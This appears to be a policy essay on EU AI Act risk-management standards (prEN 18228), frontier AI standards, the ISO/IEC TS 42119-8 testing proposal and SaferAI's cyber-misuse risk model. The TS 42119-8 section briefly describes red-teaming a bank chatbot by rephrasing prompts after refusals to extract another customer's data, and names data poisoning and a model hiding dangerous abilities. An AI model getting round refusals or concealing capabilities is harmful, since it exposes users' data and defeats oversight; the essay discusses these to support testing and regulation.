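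The draft next covers testing, with headings for a test plan, tests in real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting. The drafters took most of the vocabulary from a software testing standard. A sensible criterion would specify the sample size as well as the limit, because small samples give imprecise results. If the true rate of wrongful rejection were 7%, a test on 200 applicants with career gaps would measure it only to within about 3.5 points either way, which is too imprecise to check a 2-point limit. Even 1,000 applicants would leave a margin of about 1.6 points.

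The clause on risk control follows Article 9's order of preference, so the company first redesigns the model, which lowers the rate from 12% to 7%. That is still too high, so it adds human review, which catches half of the remaining wrongful rejections among applicants with career gaps.

| Invented example | Applicants with career gaps | Other applicants | Difference | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
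| Original model | 12% (120 people) | 4% | 8 points | No |
| After redesign | 7% (70 people) | 4% | 3 points | No |
| After human review | 3.5% (35 people) | 4% | −0.5 points | Yes |

If reviewers checked the other applicants as well and caught half of those errors, that rate would fall to 2%. The difference would be 1.5 points, which also passes.

After dealing with this one residual risk, the company must check that its controls cover every risk it identified and then evaluate the overall residual risk. The screener might also leak personal data, or misread CVs from people who trained abroad. Each risk could meet its own criterion while an applicant with both a career gap and a foreign degree still has a poor chance of fair treatment.

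The product can go on sale after a final review. The last clause covers collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. Human review is a control that can weaken over time. If busy recruiters started catching only a tenth of the wrongful rejections, the rate for applicants with career gaps would rise to 6.3%. That would be 2.3 points above the 4% rate for everyone else, and the product would no longer meet the company's criterion.

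### Why counting may not suit fundamental rights

The calculation is useful, because without it the company might never have noticed the 120 people, and 35 is far better. But it has several flaws as a test of whether the company respects rights.

The criterion covers only the difference between two groups. The company could have made the original model pass by making it worse for everyone else, raising their rate from 4% to 10%, while still wrongly rejecting 120 people with career gaps. Adding an absolute limit alongside the relative one would fix this.

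A harder problem is that the company counts rejections, while the draft defines harm as interference, which can occur without a bad outcome. If the screener unlawfully uses an applicant's health records, that is an interference even if she gets the job, but the table does not include her.

Rights also belong to individuals. Each of the 35 people can complain that the company treated them unfairly, and an average within limits doesn't answer that complaint. If the career gaps mostly come from raising children, a court looking at indirect sex discrimination would ask whether the employer had a legitimate aim and a proportionate way of pursuing it. A 2-point limit doesn't settle that, although the statistics could be good evidence for either side. For absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, no rate of interference could be acceptable.

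In answer to questions from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that putting fundamental rights into product safety law might appear as a new challenge for standards. JTC 21 has responded with an annex on rights, including about three pages on setting criteria for when an interference with rights is acceptable. But the annex is informative, so providers can follow the standard without following the annex.

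### Requiring criteria but leaving the level open

The draft standard requires providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix an acceptable level. The drafters took this rule almost word for word from the scope of ISO 14971, where it applies to manufacturers.

This choice makes sense because high-risk systems are too varied for a single number, and standard setters doubt that they have the authority to choose one. A level based on what today's models can do might also look lax within a few years, whereas a provider can tighten its criteria as the technology improves. The draft's introduction allows for other standards or regulations to require specific methods for particular systems.

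Two companies could sell nearly identical screeners, one with a limit of 2 points and the other with a limit of 10, and both could claim to have followed the standard. The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society" but leaves the provider, which has a financial interest in the answer, to work out what those values are. A note in the definitions mentions consulting the people affected, or groups that represent them, as useful when setting criteria, and an informative annex covers objective evidence, but neither is binding on providers.

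The medical comparison makes me more doubtful. A patient who accepts the risk of a pacemaker also gets the benefit, and an outside body reviews the manufacturer's reasoning before riskier devices are sold. With a CV screener, the employer gets most of the benefit and the applicant bears the risk. The Act lets providers of hiring software assess their own conformity, so nobody outside the company has to review its criteria before the product is in use. The standard would still help afterwards, since an inspector could ask for the file and see what limit the company chose and why. That is better than a mere promise of safety, but it depends on inspectors who are willing to tell a company that its limit allows too much risk.

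JTC 21 could have gone further without setting any numbers, for instance by requiring providers to publish their criteria so that customers and applicants could compare them. SaferAI argues for stated risk tolerances for much the same reason.

### Where the draft stood in December 2026

National enquiry dates differ. In Finland, the enquiry ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to the national standards body SFS (2026), which let anyone who registered read the draft and comment on it. In Germany, DIN published an English edition in June, later withdrew it, and then released an edition dated October, with comments open from 11 September to 11 November. Both editions contain the same European text, prEN 18228:2026, and the second adds a German version, so the later round seems to be due to translation rather than a change in the draft.

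No result of the enquiry was public by early December 2026. The catalogue entry lists a publication date of 30 March 2027, which is later than the boards' target.

The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286, the requested standard on quality management systems, in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* reported. It is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. Providers can use it to show that they have the quality management system the Act requires, but they still have no harmonised standard for the risk management duties in Article 9. EN 18286 took about nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would reach the Official Journal between April and August 2027, depending on whether the Finnish or the German closing date is used.

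That would still be in time, because legislators have postponed the deadlines. The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other support were available. On 29 May 2026 Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. If the standard appears in March 2027 and the Commission cites it promptly, makers of hiring software will have perhaps eight months to apply it. A second enquiry or a dispute over the text could use up most of that time.

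Corporate Europe Observatory has challenged the secrecy of the drafting. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of Working Group 2, which is responsible for prEN 18228. The Commission replied that its department responsible for AI did not receive minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for. The organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominate the work and that texts with legal effect should meet the same standards of openness as other EU law.

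The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission accepted that it has a duty to monitor the process in detail and said it has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. It also described standardisation as a private, consensus-based activity and said it had no power to interfere with the technical content, provided that the standards meet the law's requirements. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Public minutes would come too late to influence the May draft, but they could still show how Working Group 2 deals with the comments on it.

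## Bringing frontier AI risks into formal standards, 2025 to 2026

The standard Gealy co-leads will not cover most of the dangers SaferAI studies. The Commission requested it for high-risk AI systems, and the AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

### The gap between the Code and the standards

Article 40 of the Act provides for harmonised standards on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. So far the Commission has requested them only for high-risk systems, though Pouget and colleagues note that it may request more later.

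Under Articles 53 and 55, providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging codes and reviewing them as standards emerge. A harmonised standard carries more legal weight than a code because it creates a presumption of conformity. Providers who use neither must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

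On a plain reading, publishing a standard for these models would end providers' right to rely on the Code. A standard weaker than the Code could therefore leave the public worse off than no standard.

prEN 18228 covers AI systems, and providers set their acceptability criteria in the context of a system's intended purpose. Its definition of "provider" mentions companies that develop general-purpose models only because the drafters copied it from the Act. A model that writes code, translates contracts and answers medical questions has no single intended purpose. If a company builds a CV screener on such a model, the standard applies to the screener, including hazards that come from the model. It does not cover a criminal's use of the same model to write malware, because that use doesn't involve the screener.

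### The case for a frontier standard

Gealy's fullest argument on this subject is in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, the Oxford memo of October 2025, on which he is the second of 23 authors. He also discussed frontier standards on a podcast on 20 May 2026. Z/Yen's summary of the episode lists cyber threats from models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, benchmark saturation, the role of standards in the AI Act, and the balance between innovation and safety. The summary doesn't include his positions on these topics, so the memo is better evidence of what he thinks.

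The argument starts from the memo's finding that companies rarely connect their capability thresholds to the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic, for instance, has one threshold, CBRN-4, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another, AI R&D-4, for automated AI research, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they represent similar levels of risk. SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* adds that companies can easily revise loosely worded thresholds when they become inconvenient, and that nobody can judge whether safeguards are sufficient without an estimate of harm.

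Established risk standards already deal with much of this. Organisations that follow them define risk, justify their criteria and decide whether the risk left after treatment is acceptable. But the AI standards among them predate general-purpose models and lack practices that AI companies have since developed. The memo's examples include quick tests that trigger deeper ones, tests of a model with extra tools attached, and staged release. The memo also notes that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents.

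Gealy and his co-authors conclude that future standards should combine the two. A company would specify in advance which results would lead it to proceed, add safeguards, withhold the model or stop development. It would also have to explain how it turns test results into estimates of likelihood and severity.

The memo doesn't argue for a European harmonised standard in particular, and the Code already includes several of these things. The best reason to go further is probably that the Code serves an EU law, while the memo calls for practices that companies and governments can share internationally.

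### Is it too early, and are committees too slow?

Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. Ziosi was also the lead author of the proposal in the Oxford memo four months later. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a standard needs methods that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and a small change in the test data can sharply lower its score.

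They think standards can work around this. Laboratories could check that a measured property stays stable under controlled changes, rather than expect identical outputs, and report how much their results vary. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, a standard could require companies to release a system in stages and watch for harm.

SaferAI again answers with the history of nuclear power. WASH-1400, the US regulator's first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents, drew heavy criticism in 1975. But it had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to accident risk, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such events. The regulator set its benchmark of less than one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years only after years of criticism of the methods, so this history is a weak argument for putting early estimates in a standard.

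Speed is a harder problem. The memo acknowledges that standards don't keep pace with frontier AI: ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the electrical standards body IEC reviews its own every three to twelve. The best score on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks in SaferAI's framework, rose from 12.5% to 100% in two years, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026). A standard that named Cybench as its test in 2024 would have been out of date before the enquiry on prEN 18228 closed.

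The obvious remedy is to leave named tests out of the standard and require companies to choose current ones and justify their choice. Bisconti and Galisai similarly suggest that, for high-risk systems, one standard should contain general methods and separate profiles should contain specific thresholds for each sector. A smaller group of countries could also work faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives a group of the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI high ratings for responsiveness and expertise but a low rating for legitimacy. ISO/IEC SC 42, where Gealy leads his two international projects, has a much broader membership, including Brazil, Egypt and India.

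### Who would write it, and what counts as good practice

Company dominance could be worse for frontier AI than for high-risk systems, because much of the expertise is in the few companies that the standard would regulate. Under a code of conduct, experts are supposed to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, but that is difficult to enforce in a closed meeting.

Still, the alternative to a committee is often a document that companies write alone, such as their safety frameworks. Industry is also organising its own assessment criteria. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI backs an effort called Appia, which will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for outside assessors. If the formal standards include little about frontier risks, the people writing such criteria will have more freedom to decide what matters.

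The meaning of "state of the art" is another difficulty. A note in prEN 18228 explains the term as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which doesn't necessarily include experimental research. That is sensible for a CV screener, but accepted practice for frontier models may be poor. SaferAI's assessment gave the median company a score of 18% in 2025, and a standard that codified what most companies did then would have given legal protection to practices that SaferAI considers inadequate.

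Drafters could take good practice from older industries instead, as SaferAI did for governance. This doesn't help with questions that no industry has answered, such as how to show that a model isn't hiding a dangerous ability. A frontier standard written now could set strict requirements for governance, documentation and the justification of decisions, but would have to leave many technical methods open.

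### ISO/IEC TS 42119-8: benchmarks and red-teaming

Gealy's more advanced international project is ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which concerns testing. Singapore proposed it, building on toolkits that its government had developed, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. It was still a proposal in June 2025. Work began on 12 September in a joint working group of SC 42 and the international committee for software engineering, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, when a project enters the work programme, and reports that the working group has prepared a draft.

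The document will be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still in development. It covers systems that take a text prompt and produce text, such as chatbots and code generators. The full proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, describes two complementary methods. In benchmarking, testers score the system against a target they set beforehand. In red-teaming, people or other models improvise prompts to find weaknesses, biases and ways to misuse the system.

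A company testing a bank's chatbot might first ask it 1,000 questions with known answers and count the errors. Red-teamers would then try to get it to reveal another customer's details, changing their approach whenever it refused. The specification is meant to guide testers on what to cover and how to interpret and document the results, and to explain the strengths and limits of each method.

The proposal restricts red-teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model's behaviour. It also rules out specific quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. That makes the document more durable, but without a minimum, two testers could both report "no failures found" on very different evidence. If 50 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure,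 the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 prompts, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

The proposal names mostly everyday risks, including false statements, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data. Its methods could also help test whether a model assists with cyberattacks, but the proposal does not set an acceptable level of risk. Publication by ISO would also not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

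Gealy also leads a preliminary work item in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen. Committees use preliminary items to explore a subject before anyone formally proposes a standard, so this one may never become a document. Its title includes models, which the scope of prEN 18228 does not, so it looks like the most natural place for SaferAI's argument among Gealy's three known projects.

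### How SaferAI models cyber misuse

Gealy discussed SaferAI's cyber risk modelling on the podcast, though he isn't one of the main report's 20 authors. That report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much economic damage attackers would cause each year with and without AI. It models nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. These range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state hackers stealing secrets.

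The expected damage in each scenario is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They assume every step must succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success at the previous step.

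Suppose a ransomware attack has four steps. The attackers have a 40% chance of getting into the network and a 50% chance of completing each later step, so the attack has a 5% chance of succeeding. If AI raises the chance of getting in to 60%, the attack's chance of succeeding rises to 7.5%. The table uses invented numbers.

| Invented example | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
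| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $18 million |

On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the higher chance of success accounts for about 69% of the increase here and the extra attempts for 31%. A defender could conclude that it should spend more on keeping attackers out of the network than on slowing their campaigns.

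The figures without AI come from past attacks and expert review. For the figures with AI, the researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts, in effect, how likely an attacker would be to complete a particular step with an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had earlier tried this method on a single quantity in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

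SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. A computer drew thousands of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total damage. Because one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, the human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates, simulating five invented experts.

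### What the model found

With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It rose much more with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single one of the four quantities drove the increase in every scenario.

The two exceptions, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, are weak evidence that AI makes attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original data. When a few very expensive attacks raise an average, a narrower range can lower it even if attacks have become no harder.

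In the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk that the human experts predicted could be more than ten times what the simulated experts predicted. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

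A commenter on SaferAI's post questioned whether multiplying separate estimates works better than asking experts to estimate the total damage directly. The model treats its quantities as independent, although profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses make defenders spend more. Jakub Krys, who co-wrote the report, replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that separate estimates show where they disagree. He agreed that using a static model was a serious weakness and said SaferAI would like to compare the two approaches. Until it does, the breakdown seems more useful for finding disagreements than for setting a legal limit on risk.

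### When a model gets every question right

SaferAI chose benchmarks with many tasks that AI models still failed. Cybench no longer meets that condition. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both got perfect scores on the 35 of its 40 tasks that Anthropic uses, according to *Cybench*, a summary of the company's results.

The two AIs are not equally capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. But SaferAI's model can't use Cybench to tell them apart. Once an AI solves the hardest task, its score shows only that it has reached a minimum level of ability, and every estimate that depends on Cybench stays at its highest setting, however much better the next AI is.

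Even an unsaturated puzzle test measures each skill separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that real attacks link dozens of steps across several machines. To test this, it has built a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. Krys said the reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of SaferAI's approach. SaferAI is working on adding such simulations, incident records and analysis of what models do during tests.

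Murray and colleagues would ideally measure attackers' success with and without AI directly. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes such a study, which AISI commissioned, on people with less than expert skills. But nobody can run a realistic trial with state hackers or test a model that doesn't exist yet, so forecasts will still need expert judgement.

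### Whether any of this has entered a standard

SaferAI's cyber model does not appear in the public parts of prEN 18228. The proposal for TS 42119-8 contains no equivalent, and the preliminary item has no public text. The Code of Practice calls for risk modelling, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a reason for the work. But the Code came out five months before the cyber report, so it can't have drawn on the report's results.

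The Commission is meanwhile buying similar work. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reported in November that the Commission's AI Office had set up a consortium to model cyber risks from advanced AI and standardise tests of offensive abilities. Woollacott names three members, the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and the French testing laboratory LNE, but not SaferAI. The consortium will also assess models at the AI Office's request, so its methods could influence how the Commission enforces the Act long before any committee agrees on a frontier standard.
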